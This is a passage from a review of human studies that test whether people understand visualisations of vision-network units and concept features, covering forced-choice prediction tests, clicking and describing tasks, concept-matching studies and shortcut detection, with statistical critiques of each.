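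In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues made the standard test harder in another way. They kept the nine examples but chose new photographs with less extreme activations, starting at the unit's 99th percentile. Among 50,000 images, that is about the 500th from the top. In the bird classifier, if nothing else ranks between the gulls and the 2,000 other pale birds, the 500th image shows one of those other birds, with an activation of 2. A viewer who had concluded "gull" from the nine prototype images would have to recognise that the unit also responds to this bird.

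They ran the harder versions on two networks, ResNet-50 and a network of the same design trained with CLIP's method on images and captions. With photographs as examples, scores dropped steeply at the first step and kept falling at the 95th and 85th percentiles. With synthetic images, scores fell close to 50 per cent at the first step. Units that were easy to predict in the standard test were not reliably easy in the harder versions, so a consistent-looking row of top images is a poor guide to how well people can predict the rest of a unit's range.

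Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder test was unfair. If a unit's strongest activations formed a separate group, the examples and the new photographs might illustrate two different behaviours. The researchers found no separate group, since the activations tapered off smoothly. But a unit can respond to different things at different strengths without a gap in between, as Oikarinen and Weng's snow-and-dogs neuron does. In that case, the low scores would still show that people had learned from the examples only what activates the unit most strongly.

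### Nine networks, nearly the same score

Zimmermann and colleagues designed their 2023 study mainly to compare networks and find out whether units had become easier to understand as networks grew and trained on more data. They tested 84 units per network, and about 30 people judged each unit. Over 1,900 people gave more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed all the quality checks.

With photographs, people predicted correctly about 80 per cent of the time for every network, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. People did slightly worse with the newer designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer ViT, than with GoogLeNet, even though the newer designs classify images far more accurately.

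Testing each of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Researchers have therefore looked for machine substitutes for the participants, as in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023).

These comparisons also assume that testing single neurons is fair to every network. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024), Colin, Goetschalckx and others ran a similar test with people on convolutional networks. They compared neurons with dictionary directions, which are directions that a second method, such as a sparse autoencoder, finds in a layer's activations. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues later summarized this work in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), writing that testing only neurons can hide differences between networks because superposition affects some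 networks more than others. One network may look harder to understand than another only because it spreads its concepts over more neurons.

### Answering by elimination

A participant can pass the forced-choice test without understanding the strongly activating images. If one of the new photographs clearly resembles the weakly activating images, the other must be the answer. After the experiment, some of Borowski and colleagues' participants described this strategy. The researchers said they were often surprised when people chose correctly.

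Colin and colleagues give an example in which one new photograph obviously belongs with the images of corn that weakly activate the unit. It is easy to tell that the unit does not detect corn, but hard to say what it does detect.

To find out how much this matters, they replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of the ranking, at position 25,000 of 50,000, and left the rest of the trial unchanged. If people relied only on the strongly activating images, their scores should have dropped to 50 per cent. Participants still scored 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 (2,480 trials, 62 participants) and 53.6 per cent for the vision transformer ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials, 46 participants), both significantly above 50 per cent.

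The baseline is therefore higher than 50 per cent, and it differs between networks. Measuring from the new baselines reverses a ranking from 2023, when ResNet-50 looked easier to understand because it scored 83 per cent and ViT-B/32 scored 80 per cent. ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline, and ViT-B/32 is 26 points above (27 by Colin and colleagues' figures, presumably because they used unrounded scores).

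The reversal depends on how one makes the correction, however. Suppose that participants know the answer from the strongly activating images in a share $k$ of the trials, and in the rest are right as often as the baseline $b$. The score is then

$$\text{score} = k + (1-k)\,b , \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{\text{score} - b}{1 - b} .$$

| Network | Score | Baseline | Difference in points | $k$ |
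|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 60.0% | 23 | 57.5% |
| ViT-B/32 | 80% | 53.6% | 26.4 | 56.9% |

By this measure the two networks are practically tied. Subtraction favours the network with the lower baseline because its score has more room to rise. The control experiment gives a good reason to distrust the old ranking but only weak support for reversing it.

Elimination can also teach people something true about a unit. The weakly activating images may contain something that suppresses the unit, like the long neck that lowered the activation of the imagined gull-or-swan unit. People learn this from the weakly activating images, not from the prototype images, so a display with only a top row wouldn't teach it to them.

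A second reason not to use 50 per cent as the baseline comes from *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (Passi, Robinson and Bonner, 2026), which ran a similar test on an untrained network with random weights. For each channel in the last layer, the researchers took the 48 images that activated it most and the 48 that activated it least, and divided each group into two sets of 24. Participants saw one set and chose which of two other sets, one with high activations and one with low, it resembled.

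| Network | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 68% |
| Trained on 10,000 images without labels | 87% |
| Trained on about a million labelled images | 96% |

The second network learned by what the researchers call efficient coding. Each layer compresses its input into the directions in which natural images vary most. When they trained only the last layer this way and left the others random, participants scored 60 per cent.

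Random filters still respond to colour and brightness, which is probably how people could match the untrained network's sets. Twenty-four images also give people more information than nine, so 68 per cent isn't the right baseline for the standard test. Testers can find the right baseline by including units from an untrained copy of the network. If people can predict a trained unit no better than those, it may still have a recognisable pattern, but the pattern didn't necessarily come from training.

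### Clicking and describing

To keep people from answering by elimination, Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two pictures with two new tasks, one about where a unit is active and one about what it responds to.

Both begin with the same display, which contains one synthetic image, the nine photographs that activate the unit most, and a heatmap for each photograph. The synthetic image is made with a newer method than the one Borowski and colleagues tested. The heatmaps are attribution maps made with RISE, the random-masking method.

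In the first task, participants see a new photograph and click where they think the unit's concept appears. In the second, they write a short description of the concept and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

The units were sparse autoencoder features from the final representation of six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, had learned to classify labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which learn from very large datasets so that people can use them for many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images with text.

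To compare similar features across models, Colin and colleagues fitted a simple classifier on top of each model. They then took one image from each of 559 broad ImageNet categories and, for each model, selected the three features that mattered most to classifying each image. Some features were selected for several images, which left between 545 and 1,305 different features per model.

The study recruited about 440 people and kept the 377 who passed the practice and attention checks and finished in a reasonable time. These participants gave about 13,400 responses, each one click or one description.

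#### Scoring a click

A click lands on a pixel of the new photograph's own RISE heatmap, which participants don't see. Let $p$ be the share of pixels whose value is no higher than the value at the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the same share for the map's mean value. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5 - 0.5\,\dfrac{p_\mu - p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu , \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

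A click on the highest value scores 1, and a click on a pixel with the mean value scores 0.5. Suppose a new gull photograph has a heatmap with one small bright region, so that the mean is higher than 80 per cent of the pixels and $p_\mu = 0.8$. A participant clicks on the wing, where the value is higher than 95 per cent of them. The score is

$$s = 0.5 + 0.5 \cdot \frac{0.95 - 0.8}{1 - 0.8} = 0.875 .$$

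Random clicking on such a map would score 0.35 on average, not the 0.5 that Colin and colleagues describe as chance. Four fifths of the clicks would land below the mean and average 0.25, and the rest would average 0.75. Random clicking averages 0.5 only if the mean lies in the middle of the ranking. The formula therefore doesn't put every map on quite the same scale, so small differences between models warrant some caution.

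#### Scoring a description

Colin and colleagues score descriptions for plausibility and agreement. To measure plausibility, they cut a small square around the brightest point of each of the nine heatmaps and use CLIP to score how well the description matches these squares. The actual scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, compared with an average of 0.19 for descriptions paired with the wrong feature. To measure agreement, they use a language model to score how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are.

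CLIP was both the scoring model and one of the six models tested, so its scores might have been biased towards its own features. Six other scoring models gave broadly similar rankings, and all six, including SigLIP, ranked SigLIP's features last.

### The six models

The scores are medians, except for confidence, which is an average. The clicking scores are out of 100.

| Model | Clicking | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
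|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models did worse than ViT-B, which is about the same size, on clicking, plausibility and agreement. The differences in plausibility are small in absolute terms but larger relative to how far the models exceed the baseline of 0.19. SigLIP exceeds it by 0.063 and ViT-B by 0.083.

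Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may develop features that work well but that people can't easily understand. The choice of images may also have contributed. The displayed photographs, the classifier used to decide which features mattered and the data for the sparse autoencoders all came from ImageNet, a collection built around object classes, which probably suits models that learned to name classes. Results could differ on satellite images or street scenes.

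They also found no significant correlation between people's scores and how well the models classify images, outline objects or tell which parts of a picture belong to the same object. They conclude that a model's capability and the clarity of its features are largely independent, but six models are too few to establish that. The correlation between plausibility and performance at outlining objects was −0.77, which would be a strong negative relationship if it held up with more models, but with six it isn't significant ($p = 0.072$). The results do rule out the assumption that better models automatically have clearer features, which the 2023 study had already ruled out for neurons.

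### Confidence is a poor guide

Participants were most confident when they described DINOv2's features. Its displays gave them the impression of understanding, but DINOv2 ranked last on clicking and on agreement between people's descriptions, and second to last on plausibility, or how well the descriptions matched the images.

This matters for anyone who judges a display by looking at it, because DINOv2's features produced rows of images that seemed to make sense. Colin and colleagues note that an earlier paper, *PURE*, had treated DINOv2 as a reference for interpretable features.

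Across the six models, participants' confidence correlated weakly with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30). They were second most confident with ViT-B, which had the best scores for clicking and agreement, and least confident with SigLIP, which scored poorly throughout. They were most confident with DINOv2, even though they understood its features less well, but its lead was small because the averages for all six models fell between 3.38 and 3.68.

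Confidence was more informative in the forced-choice test. Zimmermann and colleagues found that confident answers were more often correct for almost all of their nine networks when participants saw photographs, but for at most two when they saw synthetic images. Being told after every trial whether they were right may have helped these participants judge their own answers, and someone looking at a published display gets no such feedback.

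To test whether a display works, its maker should ask several people to describe the unit separately, then compare the descriptions. In the invented example, if three people write "gull", "water" and "white bird", their disagreement suggests that the display may not work, even if all three are sure of their answers.

### Do focal maps make a unit easier to understand?

The best predictor of people's scores was how concentrated the heatmaps were. Colin and colleagues measured this with the Hoyer index. For a map with $n$ values $x_i$, none of them negative, it is

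$$H = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \dfrac{\sum_i x_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}}}{\sqrt{n} - 1} .$$

The two grids from the bird classifier show its extremes. The gull's grid has one cell at 10 and 48 at 0, so the fraction in the numerator is $10/10 = 1$ and $H = (7-1)/(7-1) = 1$. The other pale bird's grid has 49 cells at 2. The fraction is $98/14 = 7$, and $H = 0$. (Colin and colleagues apply the index to the pixels of the RISE heatmaps, averaged over each feature's nine photographs and then over all the features of a model.)

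Across the six models, concentration correlated at 0.91 with the clicking score, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. The proposed explanation is that a small bright region gives viewers something definite to look at, such as an object part or a texture, whereas a diffuse map leaves them to guess what the bright regions share. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored almost nine points higher on clicking than DINOv2.

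But each correlation rests on six points, one per model. Models that differ in concentration also differ in other ways, and six models are too few for any analysis to separate the causes. Models that agreed with people about which broad kinds of things are similar also tended to have clearer features, and Colin and colleagues acknowledge that the two properties may go together. They calculated more than thirty correlations, so one or two would probably have looked significant by chance, though a chance correlation is very unlikely to be as high as 0.99.

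The index also ignores where the bright pixels are, so scattered specks can score as high as one compact spot. A second measure, based on how well the heatmaps compress, is more sensitive to grouping. It was significantly related only to agreement.

Zimmermann and colleagues had looked for a similar effect in 2023 by comparing individual units. They expected units with a clear peak in their activation maps to be easier for participants, but found no reliable relationship. The two results may not conflict, because the earlier participants never saw a map, so a sharp peak couldn't have guided them, while Colin and colleagues showed nine heatmaps in every trial. Focal maps might make the display easier to read without making the concept simpler. Showing the same features to two groups, one with heatmaps and one without, could test this.

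### What clicks and descriptions leave open

The clicking task treats the RISE heatmap as the truth about where the concept appears. If the heatmap is wrong, someone who understands the feature perfectly will get a low score. Colin and colleagues checked for this by scoring the same clicks against maps from HSIC, another method that alters the image.

| Model | Clicking score with RISE | Clicking score with HSIC |
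|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 |

ViT-B still ranks first, and DINOv2 and SigLIP are still at the bottom, though those two swap places. ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrinks from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S falls behind both DINOv3 and CLIP. The advantage of the labelled models is therefore less secure than it appeared from the first set of scores. Both methods alter the image, so they may also share some errors.

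Even with a perfect heatmap, a click can't distinguish properties that occupy the same pixels, such as "gull" and "white shape". People also can't answer that the concept is absent from the picture, so their clicks don't show whether they would expect the unit to respond to a gull on a red roof.

A description can make that distinction, but the plausibility score measures how well the words fit the squares cut from the nine photographs, not whether they describe what activates the unit. If all nine show part of a gull with water behind it, "gull" and "seabird over water" may both score well, whichever property activates the unit. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that they use the score as a substitute because there is no reliable way to check a description against a feature of the models they test.

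The examples again come only from the top of each feature's range. Zimmermann and colleagues found the sharp fall at the 99th percentile when they tested neurons. Sparse autoencoder features might do better there, but this experiment doesn't test that.

Participants also saw the synthetic image, the photographs and the heatmaps together, so we can't tell from the scores which of them helped. The closest evidence is the 2021 occlusion experiment, in which Zimmermann and colleagues found no gain from mixing synthetic images with photographs or from blurring everything except the most important patch. That experiment tested one older network, with a different task and an older method of making synthetic images. For now, when space is limited, there is better evidence for printing a few more photographs, including weakly activating ones, than for adding a synthetic image.

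## Can people recognise and name the concept?

Researchers who propose a new way of finding concepts usually test whether people can tell one concept's prototype images from another's, whether they recognise what the images show, and whether different people give them the same name. They rarely ask participants to predict which picture will activate a unit. A clear display does well on the first three tests but can still give people the wrong idea of the unit.

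### A matching question

Grobrügge and colleagues tested HU-MCD against two earlier methods, ACE and MCD. Participants saw a photograph with one region highlighted and five candidate concepts from the same class, each shown as ten prototype images. They chose the concept the region belonged to. If they were unsure, they could choose up to three candidates or none. They also marked which of the five sets they recognised and named each of those in one or two words.

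If the bird classifier were tested this way, the photograph might show a gull with its wing highlighted, and the five sets might show wings, beaks, legs, water and sky.

The researchers drew the five candidates at random from the ten most influential concepts of the class. There were 300 different questions, ten for each combination of the three methods and ten classes, which included airliners and tailed frogs. Each of the 41 participants answered 15 questions, five per method, and received £3 plus 3 pence for every correct match.

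| | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions matched correctly | 70.24% | 42.93% | 31.22% |
| Candidate sets called recognisable | 67.12% | 45.66% | 50.34% |
| Similarity of names for the same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of names for different concepts in a class | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

They compared names by representing each one with GloVe word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar texts, and averaging the cosine similarity over pairs. The first kind of similarity should be high and the second low.

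The matching scores correspond to 144, 88 and 64 correct answers out of 205 per method. HU-MCD's lead over both other methods is too large to attribute to chance ($p < 0.001$).

### What guessing would score

Grobrügge and colleagues do not explain how they scored answers with several picks. If one right pick was enough, someone guessing at random among the five candidates would be right 20 per cent of the time with one pick and 60 per cent with three. Participants could then have reached MCD's 31 per cent by guessing, with an average of about one and a half picks. People probably pick more candidates when the sets confuse them, so this scoring would have helped the more confusing methods. HU-MCD's true lead may therefore be larger than it looks.

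The researchers also excluded participants who scored below 20 per cent. They don't say how many, but the percentages fit 41 people exactly, so 41 must be the number who remained. With 15 questions, the rule removes anyone with fewer than three correct answers. The chance that a person who guesses every answer falls below that line is

$$P(X \le 2) = \sum_{i=0}^{2} \binom{15}{i}\, 0.2^{\,i}\, 0.8^{\,15-i} \approx 0.40 .$$

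The rule therefore excludes only 40 per cent of people who guess every answer. Those who remain average four correct answers out of 15, or 27 per cent, which is not far below MCD's 31 per cent.

The rule was unlikely to remove an attentive participant. Someone who did as well as the average with HU-MCD and ACE, and only guessed with MCD, would fall below the cutoff less than 1 per cent of the time. But the rule would also remove people who tried hard and found all three displays baffling, and their answers belong in the average.

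If ten such people had been excluded, each scoring 10 per cent with every method, counting them would lower the scores to about 58, 36 and 27 per cent. The methods would stay in the same order because everyone saw all three, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the figure of 70 per cent.

### Recognisable but hard to tell apart

Participants called MCD's sets recognisable about half the time, yet they were worst at matching regions to them. Grobrügge and colleagues attributed this to MCD's concepts within a class looking very similar. They counted the recognisable sets again, leaving out any that a participant had given the same name as another set in the same question. MCD's share fell by 11.9 points to 38.4 per cent, while HU-MCD's fell by 6.1 points to 61.0 per cent. The names people gave to the same MCD concept were also hardly more similar than those they gave to different MCD concepts.

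For the gull class, a method might produce five sets that all show white birds. A viewer would easily recognise each set and name it "white bird", but couldn't say how the five concepts differ. Testers will miss this problem if they inspect the sets one at a time, so they should show each display next to those of other units from the same class.

A matching score also depends on how different the candidates are. HU-MCD takes both the highlighted region and the prototypes from a network that outlines objects, so people can match an outlined hand to a set of outlined hands without learning anything about the classifier. Grobrügge and colleagues credit the outlines for making the concepts easier to distinguish. HU-MCD's 70 per cent therefore partly measures how well the outlining network cuts out familiar things.

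Clear outlines are still useful. One of HU-MCD's concepts for "tailed frog" consists of human hands. A reader can see at once that the classifier may be using the person holding the frog, which would be hard to notice in blurred blocks.

### The ConEx study

Elisha and colleagues used nearly the same design in 2026, with 58 participants and with ConEx in place of HU-MCD.

| | ConEx | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
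| Regions matched correctly | 72.13% | 58.47% | 34.32% |
| Candidate sets called recognisable | 70.48% | 49.51% | 62.28% |
| Similarity of names for the same concept | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Similarity of names for different concepts in a class | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

The pattern is the same, including the gap between how often people recognised MCD's concepts and how often they could match them. But ConEx had an advantage in naming, because its concepts begin as phrases that the language model GPT-4o lists for each class, such as "floppy ears" for golden retrievers. People were asked to find a short name for pictures that had been selected using one. The test would not have included a pattern that the classifier uses but that has no ready name.

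The statistics also give reason for caution. ACE's lead over MCD in matching was 12 points in the earlier study ($p = 0.029$) and 24 points in this one ($p = 0.028$), which had more participants. For recognisability, the gap grew from 5 to 13 points, but the p-value fell only from 0.38 to 0.35. A wider gap in a larger sample would normally give a much smaller p-value. Until someone explains this, it is better not to count the study as independent confirmation of the HU-MCD results.

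Participants also rated ConEx's sets of concepts on a ten-point scale, giving 8.3 for clarity, 7.9 for meaningfulness and 8.5 for how well they fit the class. There are no ratings of another method for comparison. Because a language model listed the typical attributes of each class, one would also expect the concepts to fit the class well whatever the classifier uses.

### The same images with and without maps

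These studies always show prototypes and highlighting together, so we can't tell from their scores how much the highlighting helps. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested this in their study of FaCT. They took 200 sparse autoencoder features from a convolutional network, half from an early layer and half from a late one, and made two displays of each. Both had the same ten top images, but only one included attribution maps. For comparison, they added displays of 60 ordinary channels with maps, for a total of 460 displays.

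They divided the displays among ten groups of volunteers. Each of the 38 people who completed the survey rated 46 displays from 1 to 5 for how interpretable and consistent they were. Nobody saw the same feature both with and without maps, so an idea they got from the maps couldn't affect their rating of the version without them.

People rated the features far higher than the channels. Adding maps raised the ratings, particularly in the early layer, where the average gain was about half a point. The rating rose by 3 points for a feature that responds to background and by 2.5 for one that responds to upward curves. This makes sense, since a viewer looking at ten photographs of unrelated objects has little reason to notice a curve until a map highlights it.

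Activation maps can also provide evidence against a name. The instructions included a set of images that seemed to share the colour black, but the maps covered only some of the black areas, which suggested that the concept was not blackness.

The half-point gain may be partly due to chance. The published comparison covers only features that scored 2.5 or less without maps, and each version had fewer than four ratings on average. With so few ratings, some features score low by chance. Suppose people in general would rate a feature 3, but the four who saw it without maps gave it an average of 2.5. Four other people would probably rate the same display about 3, which would look like a half-point gain. This effect is called regression to the mean. The two large gains are also among the four biggest found in the early layer, so chance probably inflated them too. A comparison across all 200 features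 would avoid the problem.

The study also gives a hint of what people respond to when they rate a display. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues devised an automatic score for how similar the highlighted regions of a feature's images are. For each image $I$, they used DINOv2 to summarise the highlighted region as a list of numbers, $e_I$. They then compared all pairs of images, weighting each image by its share $s_I$ of the feature's total activation:

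$$C = \sum_{I \ne J} s_I\, s_J \cos(e_I, e_J) ,$$

and subtracted the value that random maps would give. For features in the late layer, this score correlated positively with the ratings of all 38 participants, and for 20 of them the correlation was above 0.7. When people call a feature interpretable, they seem to mean largely that its highlighted regions look alike.

### Good parts and poor matches

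People can judge both the parts that a part-prototype network stores and the regions that it matches to them in new photographs. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) tested six such networks and ACE on photographs of birds, cars, and wild and domestic cats and dogs.

Workers recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk first had to answer seven practice questions without a mistake. In one experiment, they saw stored parts from two methods and chose the better one, both or neither. In another, they saw two pairs of images. Each pair showed a stored part and the region that the network had matched to it, and workers chose the pair whose regions were more alike, both or neither.

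| Method | Stored parts accepted | Matches accepted as similar |
|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.18% | 42.98% |
| ProtoTree | 89.56% | 34.97% |
| ProtoPNet | 65.50% | 40.41% |
| ProtoPool | 61.11% | 31.71% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.26% | 35.03% |
| ACE | 53.25% | 30.56% |
| SPARROW | 51.79% | 36.74% |

Workers accepted nearly all of TesNet's parts but fewer than half of its matches. The gap is even wider for ProtoTree. A viewer who accepts a stored part, such as a beak, may therefore not understand why the network matched it to a new photograph. ACE doesn't match photographs to stored parts, so the workers instead compared two patches from the same concept. They found fewer than a third of these pairs similar, a poor result for patches meant to illustrate one idea.

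The wording of the question affects whether people accept stored parts. Davoodi and colleagues told workers that a good patch contains only "relevant and identifying regions/parts of the subject", and asked them to imagine someone pointing to the patch as the reason why the picture shows a bird. A patch of water behind a gull would fail this test, although anyone can recognise water and the network may be using it. The workers were judging whether the part was a good reason as well as whether they understood it, so a display that accurately shows that a classifier depends on the background would get a low score.

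How the image region is marked can also affect people's judgements. ProtoPNet usually draws a rectangle, which can include part of a bird even when the heatmap inside it is brightest on the background. Davoodi and colleagues outlined only the area where the activation was above 70 per cent, because people shown the rectangle might have approved of a part that the heatmap doesn't mark.

### Five people sort the same maps

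In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, an early study of agreement, participants chose the concepts themselves. Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) trained a small network for each of 12 bird species to reproduce the classifier's score from 5 features instead of 4,096. For each photograph, they kept the features that together supplied at least 90 per cent of the evidence for the species and drew a map of each one, about 1,500 maps in all.

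Five annotators sorted each species' maps into groups and named the groups. The researchers hadn't sorted the maps by feature beforehand, and annotators could leave out any map they couldn't make sense of. For most species, they left out between 20 and 40 per cent of the maps. They mostly agreed on which ones to leave out. The most common outcome was that all five named a map, and the next most common was that none did.

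Hamidi-Haines and colleagues compared two people's groups by matching each group from one person with at most one from the other. Of the maps both people had named, an average of 78 per cent fell into matched groups. The average rose to 91 per cent when one group could match several of the other person's, as when one person's "wing" covered the other's "open wing" and "body".

People agreed less reliably on the words. One person might write "beak" and another "nose" for the same group, and the researchers warn against assuming that a word means the same to everyone. Comparing names alone, as the HU-MCD study did, can therefore underestimate how far people agree. It can also overestimate agreement, because word vectors give fairly high similarity to related words with different meanings, such as "black" and "white".

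The agreed groups did not match the features well. For each feature, Hamidi-Haines and colleagues identified the main group, the one containing the most of its maps. Only 48 to 58 per cent of all named maps, depending on the annotator, belonged to their feature's main group. Some of the mismatch comes from fine distinctions, since annotators might split the maps of a head feature between "eye" and "head". But people agreed with one another about what the maps showed much more than their groups matched the network's features. Five annotators are enough to show that this can happen, but too few to show how common it is.

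### Everyone can agree and be wrong

Suppose 100 people see the nine images of gulls over water and all write "water". The display would pass a test of agreement, and also a test of recognisability because water is easy to recognise, but the unit may respond to gulls.

Asking more people would not help. The unit can affect their answers only through the display. If $f$ is the unit and $D$ the display, then

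$$P(\text{names} \mid D, f) = P(\text{names} \mid D) .$$

Two units with the same display will get the same names, no matter how many people are asked. A larger study gives a better estimate of what the display conveys, but no information about the unit beyond what the display contains.

People can also agree because they share a habit of naming objects, so they will probably converge on "gull" or "water" even if the unit responds to an edge or to traces of image compression. In the BERT experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues, annotators found patterns even in most sets produced by random directions. The studies of HU-MCD, ConEx and FaCT did not ask people about random directions, so we can't tell how much of HU-MCD's 67 per cent for recognisability reflects something the classifier learned.

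Correct matching is stronger evidence than agreement on a name, because the right answer depends partly on the classifier's activations. People who match new regions correctly are sorting those regions roughly as the classifier does, at least among the five candidates. With HU-MCD's outlines, they could also see whether the highlighted region is the gull or the water. But a viewer who thinks the concept is "gull" would still choose the same set as one who thinks it is "white shape". The describing task of Colin and colleagues has the same limit.

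Researchers who use these tests can reasonably reply that coherence is necessary, because a display that nobody can make sense of explains nothing, however accurately it represents the unit. Davoodi and colleagues claim only that a model which fails their tests would not be a good interpretable model. The others pair their participant studies with separate tests of faithfulness, meaning whether the explanation reflects what the model computes. Grobrügge and colleagues, for example, covered up concepts in photographs in order of their calculated relevance and recorded how quickly the classifier's accuracy fell. They also started with fully covered photographs and uncovered the concepts in the same order. HU-MCD did better than ACE in both tests, and about as well as MCD or better.

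Faithfulness needs its own test because a method whose concepts people can easily tell apart may still rank the importance of those concepts poorly. Participants matched regions to ACE's concepts more accurately than to MCD's, but ACE's rankings were less faithful than MCD's in two studies. When Grobrügge and colleagues uncovered concepts one by one, ACE's order of importance was hardly better than a random order. Elisha and colleagues ran a similar test on the same type of network, and MCD scored 48.2 to ACE's 44.9, where higher is better.

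A display may pass both kinds of test and still have the wrong name. If covering the regions where the unit is active lowers the classifier's score for "gull", those regions matter to the decision. But the score could fall in the same way whether the unit responds to gulls, feathers or white shapes on blue. Choosing between these names still requires test pictures such as the gull on a red roof.

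## Do the displays help people understand the model's decisions?

Someone can know what a unit responds to and still not know why the classifier called a photograph a gull. Understanding the decision can mean knowing which properties of the photograph the model used, predicting which class it will choose, or telling whether its choice is right, and researchers have tested people on all three. Concept displays clearly helped participants who knew in advance which property to look for. The benefits were smaller or absent in other tests, and in one the display led most participants to the wrong answers.

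Some recent studies of new methods don't test whether people understand the model's decisions. Elisha and colleagues had people match regions to concepts and name the concepts. In one part of the user study for *ProDG* (2026), a method that generates prototypes, participants saw an image and chose which of two explanations matched it better. One explanation started from the class names that the image activated most strongly, and the other started from random classes. Participants could choose by noticing which explanation showed similar animals, regardless of what the model had based its decision on.

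### When the background repeats

All nine gull images show water. This may be because the classifier relies on water, in which case it could fail on a gull in a field, so the repetition should make viewers trust the classifier less. *When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026) tested whether it does.

The study's 59 participants evaluated a simulated AI that labelled pictures of people near railway tracks as dangerous or not dangerous. In each of 128 trials, participants first said whether the label was correct. They then saw five other pictures that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way, and rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI had done its job.

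The researchers varied the person's distance from the tracks, direction and action, as well as the background. For each feature, either all five other pictures matched the labelled one, which implied that the AI used that feature, or only two or three did. The background was irrelevant to the danger, because all the photographs came from one railway testing facility and their backgrounds differed only in surface details.

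| Feature | Rating when it matched in all five | Rating when it varied | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 60.1 | 48.5 | 11.6 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 | 8.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 | 6.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 | 1.4 |

Participants rated the AI higher when it kept to the relevant features, but they didn't rate it lower when it kept to the background. The small difference between their ratings for repeated and varied backgrounds isn't statistically significant. Of the 59 participants, 40 rated the two within 5 points of each other, 14 preferred the repeated background, and 5 preferred the varied one.

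When the distance varied, participants even gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same. Varying distance with an unchanged background is a typical sign of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on something that merely accompanies the relevant feature in its training images. An instruction video had warned participants that too much similarity raises doubts about whether the AI will recognise other images.

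Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have answered the easier question of whether the pictures got the important features right. A rating can't show whether someone overlooked the repeated background or noticed it and didn't mind. Asking directly whether the AI had used the background would have distinguished these cases.

The task was easier than judging a real display in one respect, because the background repeated exactly, whereas images in a real display might share something subtle like sunny weather. But repetition in a real row is weaker evidence. The nine gulls are all over water because the probe set contains no gulls anywhere else, so a viewer who ignores the water isn't necessarily making a mistake.

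Müller (2025), *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, ran an earlier experiment with a similar design and also asked the 33 participants to write down what the AI had seen. Some sets of five pictures shared only a surface detail, such as red clothing or an umbrella. Participants gave these sets the lowest average rating, 31.9, compared with 62.8 for sets that closely matched the labelled picture. Yet only 42 per cent of their descriptions of the surface-detail sets mentioned any surface detail, and some people wrote only "person" or "man". Participants could tell that something was wrong but often didn't identify what the AI was supposedly using.

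### Finding the properties a model uses

Studies that simulate an AI have no real network to check participants' answers against. *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) used a real network trained on images generated for the study, which made it possible to measure which properties the network used and mark participants' answers accordingly.

The images show two abstract animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each with a spine of four blocks and legs made of another four. One pair of legs sits further in on a Peeky and further out on a Stretchy. On a scale from 0 to 1, Peekies have leg positions up to 0.52 and Stretchies from 0.48 upwards, so a position between 0.48 and 0.52 could belong to either animal.

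The researchers gave the network two other clues. When the legs were ambiguous, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so colour helped to tell them apart. The blocks were mostly cubes on obvious Peekies and mostly rounded on obvious Stretchies, so their shape added no information beyond what the legs provided. Background colour and posture were unrelated to the type of animal.

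After training, the network classified 96.7 per cent of test images correctly. Sixt and colleagues then changed one attribute at a time. Changing the leg position reversed 41.7 per cent of predictions, compared with 7.1 per cent for colour, 3.9 per cent for block shape and 2.6 per cent for background. Although the figures for shape and background are close, changes in shape tended to push the network's score in a consistent direction, while changes in background pushed it in random directions. The correct answers were therefore that the legs, colour and block shape are relevant and the background and posture are not.

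#### Three displays of the same network

The main study had 240 participants, all with an academic degree. They watched three short tutorial videos and had to pass comprehension questions. The researchers assigned 80 of them at random to each of three displays, with 50 images in every display.

The plain examples were a grid of pictures in five columns, sorted by the network's score. The outer columns held pictures that the network classified with very high confidence, and the middle column held those it classified with low confidence. This grid was the baseline for judging the other displays.

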